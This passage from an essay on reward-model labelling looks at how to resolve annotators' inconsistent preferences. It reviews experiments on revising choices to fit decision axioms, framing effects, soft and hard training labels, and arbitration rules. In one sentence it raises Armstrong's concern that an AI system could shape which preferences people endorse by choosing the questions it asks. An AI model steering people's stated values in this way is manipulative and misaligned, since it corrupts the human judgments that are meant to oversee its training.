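In the third part, participants saw each conflict between an accepted rule and their own choices. The screen matched their lotteries to the circles in the diagram and explained in neutral terms that the rule would have chosen differently. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave everything as it was. Because they had picked the rule themselves, they had less reason to feel that an expert was correcting them. The researchers recorded 468 such violations:

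| Axiom | Broke it at least once | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 85% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 75% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Consistency | 46% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 43% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 38% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Branch independence | 24% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
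| **All six axioms** | | **468** | **47%** | **13%** | **37%** |
| **All six opposites** | | **124** | **20%** | **35%** | **33%** |

(The second column counts only people who had accepted the axiom. In the few remaining cases, people changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule, or changed their choices and dropped the rule as well.)

When people resolved a conflict, they usually favored the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the standard theory are mistakes by people's own standards.

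The figures support this better for some axioms than for others. The overall 47% depends heavily on the mix of questions, because dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations. Excluding dominance, people changed their choices to fit the axiom 59% of the time. They were most likely to do so for consistency and irrelevant alternatives, where many violations may have been slips, and least likely for dominance and independence, which they broke most often. Revision seems to correct random errors better than systematic tendencies to violate an axiom.

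People also changed their choices to fit the opposite rules in 20% of cases, which suggests that some will change their answers to fit any rule they have accepted. Those who accept a silly rule may be unusual, so the fairest comparison is among people who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite. They changed their choices to fit the axiom 40% of the time and to fit the opposite 19% of the time. Online participants changed their choices equally often for independence and its opposite (31% of violations in each case), and they dropped the two rules at nearly the same rate (24% and 22%). Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers from a less attentive sample. They may be right, but a developer's annotators are often online workers too. A developer who shows them only sensible rules can't tell whether they revised their answers after careful thought or just to comply.

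A direct choice between two rules gave a clearer result. People who had accepted both an axiom and its opposite saw the two side by side, without any lotteries, and could drop either. Of these people, 70% dropped exactly one, and in 89% of those cases they dropped the opposite and kept the axiom. This favours showing rival wordings together over asking people to approve each one separately.

The 37% of conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Fatigue probably explains some of them. Others may reflect poor understanding, since the three axioms with the most unresolved conflicts all involve comparing probabilities across several prizes. People can also have a good reason to leave a conflict unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck, drawing on the economist Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors, note that a person can hold a rule in general and still prefer to depart from it in a particular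 case, without giving up the rule or the preference. The annotator's meta-preference has this form, since he wants to go by the reply he would rely on, "unless the stakes are low". The delegation question can't capture that exception because it only lets him accept or decline the whole rule. A developer should therefore let annotators mark a case as an exception and ask what makes it one.

### Whether understanding brings acceptance

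Treating revised choices as better than the originals assumes that people come to accept a sound rule once they understand it. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, call this the understanding/acceptance principle and trace it to a 1974 paper by Slovic and Tversky. Under this principle, people who understand a rule more deeply tend to answer in line with it more often. Stanovich and West tested this with experiments and by comparing more and less reflective people. If the principle is true, the answers of those who understand a problem best are some evidence about which answer is right.

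The 1974 paper offers little support for the principle. Slovic and Tversky showed people written arguments for and against choices that broke the independence axiom or a close relative of it, and Nielsen and Rehbeck report that few people revised their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online data are mixed. Participants who scored higher on questions about the instructions were more likely to accept independence and less likely to accept its opposite, which fits the principle. The results from a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, fit it less well. When their choices conflicted with the axiom, participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores were about as likely to drop the axiom (30%) as to change their choices (27%).

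People who dropped the axiom also took longer to make their first click, 41 seconds compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the quick revisers may have had a stronger preference for the axiom, but warn that these are only correlations. An equally possible explanation is that rejecting the rule took more thought than deferring to it.

Two critics of a later article by Stanovich and West doubted that such data could settle much. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, saw little evidence that anyone could successfully use the principle to choose between rival theories of rationality. Baron (2001), in *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences*, argued that standards of rational choice rest on analysis, not consensus, so differences between people have no bearing on them. Baron's objection matters less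 for an endorsement check, which is meant to find out what a particular annotator stands by, not what everyone ought to do. But it does count against polling annotators on which wording they prefer and treating the most popular one as correct.

Developers also can't rely on annotators to overcome the effect of wording by thinking it through on their own. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave each participant one version of several decision problems and asked half of them to justify their choices. The framing effects were substantial, and they were no smaller among people who had to give reasons or who generally enjoy thinking. People may think hard about the version they see without ever imagining the other. These results conflict with the experiments in which writing down reasons weakened or removed the effect of the lives-saved and lives-lost wordings.

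### Whether people know which question measures them best

A more practical question for the developer may be which way of asking would give her the most accurate picture of what the annotator wants. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied a closely related question. In their experiment, 267 American adults made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions telling an AI model how to choose for them. Next, they decided whether the model should receive their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the model.

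The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 once with each person's choices and once with their instructions. Participants had reason to take care, because their bonus came from a randomly drawn decision that either they or one of these versions of the model had made. The model correctly predicted 74% of new choices when given the earlier choices, 71% when given the instructions, and 65% when given no information about the person. The gap between choices and instructions was statistically significant and appeared again with GPT-5.4.

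Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of putting a preference into words. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's 13 choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time, which is not significantly different from the accuracy with the choices themselves.

Participants differed widely around these averages. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and for the rest there was no difference, so it would have been useful for people to know which group they were in. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the source that worked better for them, which is not significantly better than chance. The mistakes came mostly from wrong expectations, since 82% picked a source that they expected to do at least as well as the other. On average, those who picked their instructions expected these to do better, when in fact their choices did. Those who picked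 their choices correctly expected these to do better, but greatly overestimated the difference.

The 56% figure is a slightly unfair test of self-knowledge. A gap of three percentage points is less than half a question out of 13, so luck often decided which source counted as better for a given person, and nobody could have predicted that reliably. The exaggerated expectations are stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge, because someone with good insight would have said the two sources were about equally good.

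A deeper difficulty is that Ellis and Huang score both sources by how well they predict later choices. A participant might write "never take a lottery that is worse at every sum" and then, like most people in the dominance question, take one. By this measure, his instruction would have misled the model. Nielsen and Rehbeck would show him the conflict and ask which he stands by, and he might well correct the choice. His instruction would then be the better guide to what he stands by, even though it predicted his choice less well. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it becomes unclear what a person truly prefers when statements and choices diverge, as they can when someone is impatient or wants to look good.

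This matters most for the people whose choices had the largest advantage, who often showed reversals of a kind named after the economist Maurice Allais. Someone might take $10 for certain over an 80% chance of $13.50, but then take a 20% chance of $13.50 over a 25% chance of $10. The second pair is the first with all the chances divided by four, so under the independence axiom the preference should stay the same. Nielsen and Rehbeck used this pair of questions. Of the 37 people who accepted the axiom and then broke it on these questions, 11 changed their choices, 4 dropped the axiom and 21 left the conflict unresolved. So for most of these people, their endorsements don't settle whether their choices or their principles are the better guide.

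If the developer doesn't specify whether choices or instructions should count when they conflict, the result depends on the model. Ellis and Huang gave models both, and when the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Two people with the same conflict could therefore get different treatment depending on which company's model they used.

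People therefore seem to be better judges of what should count than of what will predict their choices. When an annotator says that reliance should matter more than a good impression, he is setting the standard, and the developer has no measurement that could prove him wrong. When he says that his answers to the question about reliance will be more accurate, he is making a forecast. She can check it by collecting labels under both wordings, training a small model on each set, and seeing which model better predicts the choices he makes after reviewing his conflicts on fresh pairs. Before she looks at the results, she should commit to using those choices as the measure of accuracy and ask him whether he accepts it.

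## Turning endorsements into one verdict or training label

The annotator has told the developer that he found reply A more helpful, that he would rather have relied on reply B, and that he thinks the question about reliance should decide except when the stakes are low. Training requires a single number for each pair, so she needs an *arbitration rule*, a fixed rule that turns conflicting answers and endorsements into one result. She can drop the answer he gave under a wording he disowns, weight each answer, keep only the comparisons that come out the same under every wording, or treat the two wordings as separate questions.

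### What the label does in training

Let *d* be the score of A minus the score of B, and let *s* be the logistic function, so that *s(d)* is the probability of preferring A in the Bradley-Terry model. The developer gives "A over B" a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and "B over A" the rest. Training then tries to reduce this loss:

$$L(d) = -\left[\,w \log s(d) + (1-w)\log s(-d)\,\right]$$

Its slope is *s(d)* − *w*. While the model's probability for A is below *w*, training widens the gap in A's favour, and when the probability is above *w*, training narrows it. The loss is smallest where the two are equal, at

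$$d = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

A weight of 0.8 gives log 4, or about 1.39. This is a *soft label*.

A *hard label* sets *w* to 1. The slope is then negative at every value of *d*, so this pair always pushes A's score further above B's. Only the other data or the end of training stops the gap from growing. At a gap of 2, for example, the model already gives A an 88% chance, but a hard label would still widen the gap, while a soft label of 0.8 would narrow it.

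If the developer drops a pair, the gap between its two scores depends only on what the model learns from other pairs. A weight of 0.5 instead pulls the two scores together. The developer should use 0.5 for ties and drop pairs on which the annotator has no view.

How much the chatbot hedges depends on the soft label and on the strength, β, of the penalty for drifting from its starting point. In the standard version of this penalty, the best possible chatbot multiplies its original odds of giving A over B by *e* to the power *d*/β. With a gap *d* of 1.39 and β = 1, the odds go up fourfold. With β = 0.1, they go up about a millionfold, so a mild preference in the labels can become a near certainty in the chatbot.

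### Dropping the disowned answer

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a form of veto in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. He was worried about AI systems that infer what people want from what they do. Some methods assume that people know their true goals and try to achieve them, but people procrastinate when they would rather work, and some are prejudiced and wish they weren't. When someone's words and behaviour disagree, these methods have no way to determine which to believe.

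Armstrong would start from the preferences people reveal in their choices and correct them using two kinds of meta-preference. An *unendorsed factor* is an influence the person doesn't want, such as prejudice or worry. A *decision desideratum* is a property the person's decisions lack but the person wants them to have, such as consistency over short periods. An influence counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level, and higher-order preferences overrule lower-order ones.

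Suppose the annotator says, "A's confident tone swayed me, and I don't want it to." The tone is an unendorsed factor, so the developer drops his answer of A and trains on his other answer, B, with a hard label. A desideratum may be less useful. For example, if he says only that he wants his answers to be consistent, she still doesn't know which one to drop. If he says only that he prefers the question about reliance, she should ask whether his answer to the other question should count at all, because he may consider that question second best but still informative.

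A veto assumes that the endorsement deserves more trust than the answer it removes. A veto would have favored the accepted rule in every conflict that Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded, but their participants did so less than half the time.

Armstrong gives two examples of the danger. A wish to stop procrastinating is good, but not if acting on it reduces imagination too much. And a polite diner may take the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy, but would have left that piece if it had been the largest. This breaks a rule many people would endorse, that their choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third they don't take. Armstrong handles such cases with a preference one level up that permits the exception. The annotator's "unless the stakes are low" is an exception of this kind, and a veto has to allow it.

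He also warns that an AI system could influence which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. One of his remedies is to learn only from data the system cannot affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. The developer's nearest equivalent is to finalise the endorsement questions before labelling starts and not let the chatbot she is training write them.

### Giving each answer a weight

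Weighting the answers lets the less favoured one keep some influence. If the developer gives the reliance answer a weight of 0.8, then "A over B" gets 0.2 and the best gap is −1.39, in B's favour. Armstrong considers weighing preferences against meta-preferences but says it isn't clear how this would work. The main objection to the rule is that any particular weight looks arbitrary.

The developer can give the number a clear meaning by measuring it. She picks a random sample of conflicts, shows annotators their two answers, and counts how often those who endorsed the question about reliance settle on their answer to it. If they do so in 80% of cases, 0.8 is a reasonable forecast for unreviewed conflicts that resemble the sample. She should also measure high-stakes and low-stakes questions separately, since the annotator has told her he would treat them differently.

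If the annotator says that reliance matters four times as much to him as helpfulness, the number instead describes importance, and there is no reason it should produce a gap of 1.39. The loss also can't distinguish one torn annotator from a hundred who split 80 to 20. The developer should therefore store the original answers and endorsements along with the weight.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, would leave the weighing to the person. They describe an individual as a collection of selves, one for each context, and give none of them automatic authority, not even an imagined self unaffected by context. In the disease problem, someone who reads about lives saved should also be able to imagine reading about deaths before deciding. They cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that reasons have no fixed weights beforehand and that people assign the weights as they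 decide.

Their *self-determination criterion* compares situations by how much influences a person without their knowledge. *M* is the set of properties that affect the choice, and *K* is the set of properties the person is aware of. One situation is better than another if its unknown influences, the properties in *M* but not in *K*, are a strict subset of the other's. Suppose the annotator is swayed by A's list of documents, B's warning to check with the immigration office, and A's confident tone, but hasn't noticed the tone. If the developer tells him about it, he has no unknown influences left. The developer doesn't have to decide whether tone should matter, and the annotator may reply that confidence is a sensible clue to quality.

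The criterion can't rank every situation. If one briefing reveals the effect of tone and another reveals the effect of length, neither set of remaining influences contains the other. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest giving priority to the properties that affect behaviour most. A fully informed annotator may still choose A under one wording and B under the other, which is a harder problem for the developer because it leaves her without a label. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would accept this inconsistency, since they care whether the annotator could confront both views before choosing, not whether his final choices agree.

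### Keeping only what all wordings agree on

A developer who doesn't trust endorsements can do without them. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, say roughly that a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if they never choose y when x is available. The annotator chose A under one wording and B under the other, so neither choice is unambiguous and the developer drops the pair. Suppose a third reply, C, invents a rule about permits, and the annotator chooses both A and B over C under both wordings. The developer keeps those two comparisons, and the reward model would learn to score A and B above C, but not which of A and B is better.

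Under weak assumptions, unambiguous choices can't form a cycle. Suppose someone unambiguously chose reply A over B, B over C, and C over A. If we offered all three, they couldn't take A because C is available, B because A is available, or C because B is available. But they have to take one, so the cycle is impossible. This argument depends on choices among all three replies, so a developer who collects only pairs could still find a cycle and would need some three-way comparisons to rule it out.

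Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion ranks more options without sometimes overruling a choice. But their criterion doesn't rank options when the wording changes which one a person chooses. Goldin and Reck (2018) object in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that the method provides no information about the people whose choices depend on the frame. Bernheim and Rangel allow "principled refinements" of their criterion. One kind relies on a frame in which everyone is known to choose what they prefer. If the developer uses the annotator's endorsement to pick that frame, only his answer B remains, and she is again using the endorsement as a veto.

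Goldin and Reck, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, try to recover more from the data, even when each person has seen only one frame. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. They make four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change what customers want.
- Which default a customer gets is unrelated to how they would choose.
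- Anyone who would choose the same way under both defaults prefers what they choose.
- The default pushes choices in only one direction.

Under these assumptions, anyone who chooses against the default would have chosen the same way under the other one. The 40% who opt in want to share their data, and the 35% who opt out don't. So 75% of customers choose consistently, and about 53% of those (40/75) prefer to share.

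The same calculation works for the disease problem, where the share choosing the certain programme fell from 72% under "saved" to 22% under "die". If the wording pushes people in only one direction, 22% would choose the certain programme either way and 28% would choose the gamble either way. Half of the students are then consistent, and 44% of that half prefer the certain programme. Among all students, the share who prefer it could be anywhere from 22% to 72%.

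Noise can violate the fourth assumption, because someone who answers at random will sometimes choose A only under the wording that favours B. The method mistakes such people for consistent ones, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. Large differences in both directions, like those in the PluriHarms ratings, suggest that this could happen often in labelling. Without the assumption, the possible range for the share of customers who want to share their data widens from 40–65% to 5–100%. Most people could even choose A under both wordings when most of them prefer B. A developer who asks every annotator both questions doesn't need the assumption, because the answers show who is consistent, although the first question may affect the answer to the second.

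Consistent people may also want different things from everyone else. Suppose half of the annotators have dealt with an immigration office. Among them, 30% choose A under the question about helpfulness and 20% under the question about reliance, so 90% are consistent, and 22% of those prefer A. Among the others, 95% and 45% choose A, so only 50% are consistent, and 90% of those prefer A. If the developer pools everyone, 46% of the consistent annotators prefer A, but this figure overrepresents experienced annotators because more of them are consistent. If she instead calculates the share for each group and weights the groups equally, as Goldin and Reck recommend for groups of equal size, A's share rises to 56% and the majority verdict changes from B to A.

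This correction still assumes that consistent and inconsistent people in the same group have the same preferences. Goldin and Reck found a strong link between preferences and sensitivity to the frame in data on workplace pensions, where employees who followed the default were more likely to prefer enrolment. They also propose varying something that affects people's susceptibility to the frame but not their preferences, such as time pressure. A developer could give a random half of her annotators more time and see which reply gains support among the people who become consistent.

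The most serious objection is that the same error can affect the answers to both wordings and so go undetected. For example, an annotator might answer consistently only because long replies impress him under both wordings. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method, like ordinary inference from choices, would count such a bias as a preference.

### Treating the wordings as two questions

Some conflicts disappear because the two wordings measure different things. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it isn't a frame. Similarly, "more helpful" and "rather have relied on" may measure two qualities of a reply. The developer can keep A as the label for helpfulness and B as the label for reliance, and train a separate score for each.

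This rule applies only if the annotators agree that the questions deserve different answers, and they may have good reason to think so. An LSE blog post argues that many basic desires are vague and that there may be no uniquely correct way to combine them. Someone who chooses differently on two occasions may be making two acceptable trade-offs. On this view, we should presume that neither choice is a mistake unless we have specific grounds to think otherwise, such as a false belief. The rule makes less sense for the disease problem, since few of Frisch's students wanted its two versions treated differently.

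Keeping both answers doesn't remove the need to choose, since the chatbot can send only one reply. Suppose A leads by 2 points on helpfulness and B leads by 1.5 on reliance. A wins if the two scores have equal weight, but B wins by 0.8 points if reliance has a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. The developer now makes the decision by setting the weights instead of choosing a single label, and she can at least vary the weights by situation. That suits the annotator's exception. A user who travels while her permit is up for renewal might be unable to return, so reliance should get more weight and the chatbot should send B. For a question about a recipe, helpfulness could get more weight. But the developer has to collect twice as many labels and find a way to classify the stakes.

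For the travel question, the rules have these effects on training:

| Rule | Label for the pair | Weight on "A over B" | Effect on A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | B | 0 | Always pushes B further ahead |
| Weighting, with 0.8 on reliance | Mostly B | 0.2 | Pulls the gap towards −1.39 |
| Agreement only | None | None | None |
| Two questions | A for helpfulness, B for reliance | 1 in one score, 0 in the other | Pushes A ahead in one score and B in the other |

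The developer can't calculate which rule is right. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) find no consensus on how to handle such choices and argue that theorists should state the values behind their method. A developer could do this by choosing her rule before she sees the labels and reporting how many verdicts would change under each alternative.

### Whether there is a preference to recover

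Removing the effects of tone, length, order and wording might not reveal the annotator's real preference, because there might be nothing left in the annotator that prefers A or B. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who assume that removing distortions reveals what a person really prefers. These economists treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, take the inner agent's rationality for granted, and blame the shell for every departure from it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden find this model problematic both as psychology and as philosophy.

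This objection is most damaging to methods that estimate what inconsistent people would prefer. Goldin and Reck define preferences by how well the options serve a person's objectives, whatever the person chose, so their method requires such objectives to exist. They accept that readers who think inconsistent people have no preference worth counting should use only the results for consistent people. Bernheim and Rangel are less exposed because, as Bernheim explains in a later paper, their framework defines welfare directly by choice rather than underlying objectives. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends theories that equate welfare with the satisfaction of informed preferences against the objection.

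Whether the other rules require a hidden preference depends on how the developer interprets them. A veto doesn't require one if she treats the annotator's endorsement as his decision about how to use his answers. A weight of 0.8 doesn't require one if she reads it as a forecast of what he would choose after a review, but it does if she reads it as an 80% chance that he "really" prefers B.

### An early attempt to combine the rules

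Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to settle conflicts between people's values by asking which value is wiser. They tested their method, *Moral Graph Elicitation*, on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three chatbot prompts, which came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in such a case and summarised their answers as a value.

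Participants then read three stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers considered one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. If a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the process.

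The method combines several of the rules above. It lets different values apply in different contexts, much like treating two wordings as two questions. When two values conflict, it looks for a third that balances them, and if that fails, it leaves the conflict out, which happened about 4% of the time. It chooses the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that also score highly. A person's endorsement of his own value is therefore not decisive, because other people's judgements can lower its rank.

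Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. Klingefjord and colleagues' evidence that the winning values were better is encouraging but limited to one value, "Informed Autonomy", which came from someone with relevant experience of the abortion question. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

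The graph contained only one small cycle, which Klingefjord and colleagues took as a sign of coherence. But they had designed the stories to make each move look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to bias in the language model. If GPT-4 mostly proposed moves in one direction, few cycles could have appeared whatever participants thought. A stronger test would show half of the participants a story in which the person moves the opposite way. The researchers left the algorithm for training a model on the graph to future work.

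## Whether the endorsement questions are swayed by their own wording

Any method that gives endorsements some weight assumes that the annotator would have endorsed the same thing if the question had been worded differently. When the developer asked which question should decide the label, the annotator chose the one about reliance. If she had also asked which one to ignore, he might have looked for faults instead of merits and chosen the same question. She would then have two conflicting endorsements, and the label would still be undecided.

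Much of the evidence comes from a dispute over Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding that people accept the axioms of rational choice about 85% of the time. Critics suspected that the way the questions were asked had helped produce that figure.

### Asking about the same rules in a different way

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) repeated the three stages of that experiment with 349 people in Bonn, mostly students, but changed several features that might have inflated support for the axioms.

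Herweg and colleagues offered only four real axioms. They left out the opposite and meaningless rules because almost any rule looks sensible next to an opposite rule, which gives you the lottery you like less. They also called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule", partly because they worried that German students would feel expected to obey a rule.

The researchers in Bonn also changed the review. The original study reviewed each violation separately, and only when someone had accepted a rule and then broken it. In Bonn, everyone reviewed all four rules, including those they had declined or never broken. For each rule, the student saw all the relevant lottery choices together and could change any of them, or change their mind about the rule. The screen listed the student's choices and those the assistant would have made, but the student had to notice any inconsistency.

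The table's figures for the original study come from an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues' *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2024). That version gives 83% for consistency, while Nielsen and Rehbeck report 85%. The last three columns cover the 237 Bonn students who saw full details of how the two lotteries' prizes coincided.

| Rule | Accepted in the original study | Accepted in Bonn | Broke it at least once | Clear violations classed as intentional | Same, counting only people who had first accepted the rule |
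|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 83% | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

On average, the Bonn students accepted a rule 61% of the time. They did this before they saw the lotteries or the review, so neither can explain the drop. The new label or the absence of the absurd rules might explain it. But Herweg and colleagues also redrew three of the four rules and changed the content of one. In the original study, consistency meant making the same choice when a question was repeated. In Bonn, it meant treating two lotteries alike if they offered the same prizes with the same chances, even if the prizes were tied to different numbers in the draw. Someone could easily accept the original rule but doubt the Bonn version.

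Only transitivity kept its original diagram, so it is the best comparison. Acceptance of it fell by about 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 24 points. The redrawing therefore probably doesn't explain all of the decline in acceptance, though the students, the language and the accompanying explanations also differed. The biggest drop, 42 points, was for branch independence, whose diagram was redrawn.

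In the 2024 version, Herweg and colleagues suggest that the "choice assistant" label may have lowered acceptance. They also guess that participants in both studies assumed they were meant to tell good rules from bad ones. When the list includes absurd rules, participants count those as the bad ones and accept all the real axioms as good, but without them they sort the axioms themselves and judge the less intuitive ones bad. This would explain why acceptance varied so much more between rules in Bonn.

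The instructions may have lowered acceptance too. They included an example of an assistant that students "may not want to use", because liking one ice cream better than a second doesn't mean liking it better than a third. They also told students to pick only assistants that would make the best decision for them "in every case". Students therefore started with an example of a bad rule and a reason to reject rules.

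Showing the annotator an opposite rule, such as choosing the reply he would rather not rely on, tests whether he understands the task, but it may also make the real rule look better than it would alone. The developer can avoid this by asking about the real rule before the opposite one.

### A good reason to break a rule

Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that give people a reason to break a rule they might otherwise accept, namely the wish to avoid regret. A computer draws a number from 1 to 100, and the same number decides what both lotteries pay:

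| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 offers a 62% chance of at least €9, and Lottery 2 only 58%, so the dominance rule favours Lottery 1. But someone who takes Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing while knowing that the other lottery would have paid €30. With Lottery 2, they can miss out on at most €21.

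Whether this justifies Lottery 2 depends on how regret grows with the money missed. If regret is proportional to that amount, it gives no reason to break the rule, because the average miss is €7.62 for Lottery 1 and €7.98 for Lottery 2. If regret grows with the square of the amount, the averages are about 195 and 122, so Lottery 2 leads to much less regret on average. A person who would hardly mind missing €9 but would brood over missing €30 can therefore break the dominance rule knowingly.

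Of the students, 52% broke the rule at least once in two problems of this kind. Another 112 students saw the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which lists each lottery's prizes and chances but not which prizes occur together, and none of them broke the rule. The list makes the better lottery obvious, but it also removes the information that regret depends on, so we can't tell from the drop to zero whether the other students were confused or regret-averse.

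The review was meant to separate these groups. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the student changed their lottery choices to fit the rule and ended up accepting it, and intentional if, after the review, the student still broke the rule and ended up declining it. Each student's record on each rule counted as one case. Of the 948 cases, 59% involved no violation and 16% fitted neither description. Nearly 70% of the remaining 240 were intentional violations.

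This classification makes "intentional" the easier label to get. A student who declined a rule, broke it and then clicked through the review without reading it counts as an intentional violator, but a student had to do something to count as having made a mistake. Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their result, and answered that the student had changed their mind about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, against 3% of the mistakes. Changing their mind took more than clicking through, but in the other 71% of intentional cases the student had declined the rule from the start, so clicking through was enough.

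Leaving these people out, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, has the opposite fault, because people who reject a rule and then break it are the most likely to have broken it on purpose. In the last column of the table, which covers only people who had first accepted the rule, the intentional share is about 30 percentage points lower for every axiom, and for dominance it falls to 13%.

The two studies still disagree after allowing for this. The 2024 version applies Nielsen and Rehbeck's method to the 112 students who saw their format. When an accepted rule clashed with these students' choices, they changed the choices 11% of the time and dropped the rule 36% of the time. Nobody broke dominance in this group, so it makes sense to leave dominance out of the original study too. On the other three rules, the original participants changed their choices about 70% of the time and dropped the rule about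 2% of the time. (The Bonn figures rest on 95 violations, and a student who broke a rule twice and then dropped it counts twice.)

A change of classification or display can't alone explain a gap of that size, but the wording of the endorsement question isn't necessarily responsible. Herweg and colleagues compare the original dominance problems to optical illusions, which people would naturally want to correct once they saw through them. In their own lotteries, a thoughtful person might stand by the initial choice. This difference alone could reverse the pattern of revisions.

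One comparison within the Bonn study does hold the information constant. Of the 237 students, 122 saw the lotteries in a matrix like the one above, with coinciding prizes lined up, and 115 saw the same facts as lists of number ranges. Earlier research suggested that the matrix would make regret more salient, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they broke the rules or in which rules they accepted after the review.

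This is mildly reassuring about the presentation of the options, but it provides no evidence about the wording of the endorsement question, which was the same for both groups. The groups were also small. For a rule that half of the students accept, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 13 points, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect.

### Arguments and examples inside the check

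Some researchers have included arguments in the check itself. They worked with the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they choose. Suppose your prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. The safe option pays €10 on tickets 1 to 25. The risky option pays €12 on tickets 1 to 20 and nothing on tickets 21 to 25. Tickets 26 to 100 pay the same under both options, so under the principle this common prize shouldn't affect your choice. But if the common prize is €10, the safe option guarantees €10, and many people take it. If the common prize is nothing, they are likely to win nothing either way, and the risky option becomes more tempting.

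Maurice Allais, who devised problems of this kind, thought that a reasonable person could switch. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais meant them as an argument about how a rational person may choose, regardless of how people actually choose. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had proposed the principle, violated it when he answered one of these problems, then decided that he had made an error and corrected it.

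In 1974, Slovic and Tversky had 29 people make hypothetical choices, read an argument for the opposite choices, and then choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. The result is only suggestive, because the sample was small and no money was at stake.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 volunteers at the University of Osnabrück, who stood to win real money. Anyone who had followed the principle read Allais's case for breaking it, and anyone who had broken it read Savage's case for following it. They then made the two choices again:

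| First choices | Argument they read | People | Switched to fit the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | Allais's case for breaking it | 87 | 31 (36%) |
| Broke the principle | Savage's case for following it | 60 | 32 (53%) |

The switches nearly cancelled out: 60 people violated the principle before reading the arguments and 61 did afterwards. But the violations were now mostly of one kind, with 50 of the 61 people following Allais's pattern of choosing a sure gain when one is available and the riskier option otherwise. Most of those who had started with the reverse pattern, which has no well-known defence, gave it up.

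Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive, because 31 people switched from the principle to his pattern and only 16 switched the other way. These counts are misleading, because 87 people read his argument, while at most 42 people who had started with his pattern read the case against it. So 36% of the first group switched, compared with at least 38% of the second. Nobody repeated the choices without reading an argument, so some of the switches are probably random variation that would also appear in a retest.

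Each argument won over a substantial share of its readers. In an endorsement check, then, a developer who explains only why reliance matters will collect more endorsements of reliance, and could probably have raised support for helpfulness the same way. Showing both arguments seems fairer. Kruse tested this approach in a 2022 doctoral thesis and found that people were no more or less likely to switch when they read both arguments than when they read only the opposing one. This suggests that those who read a single argument weren't merely obeying the only advice on the screen. According to Herweg and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse's 2025 follow-up again found that participants often stood by choices that broke the principle.

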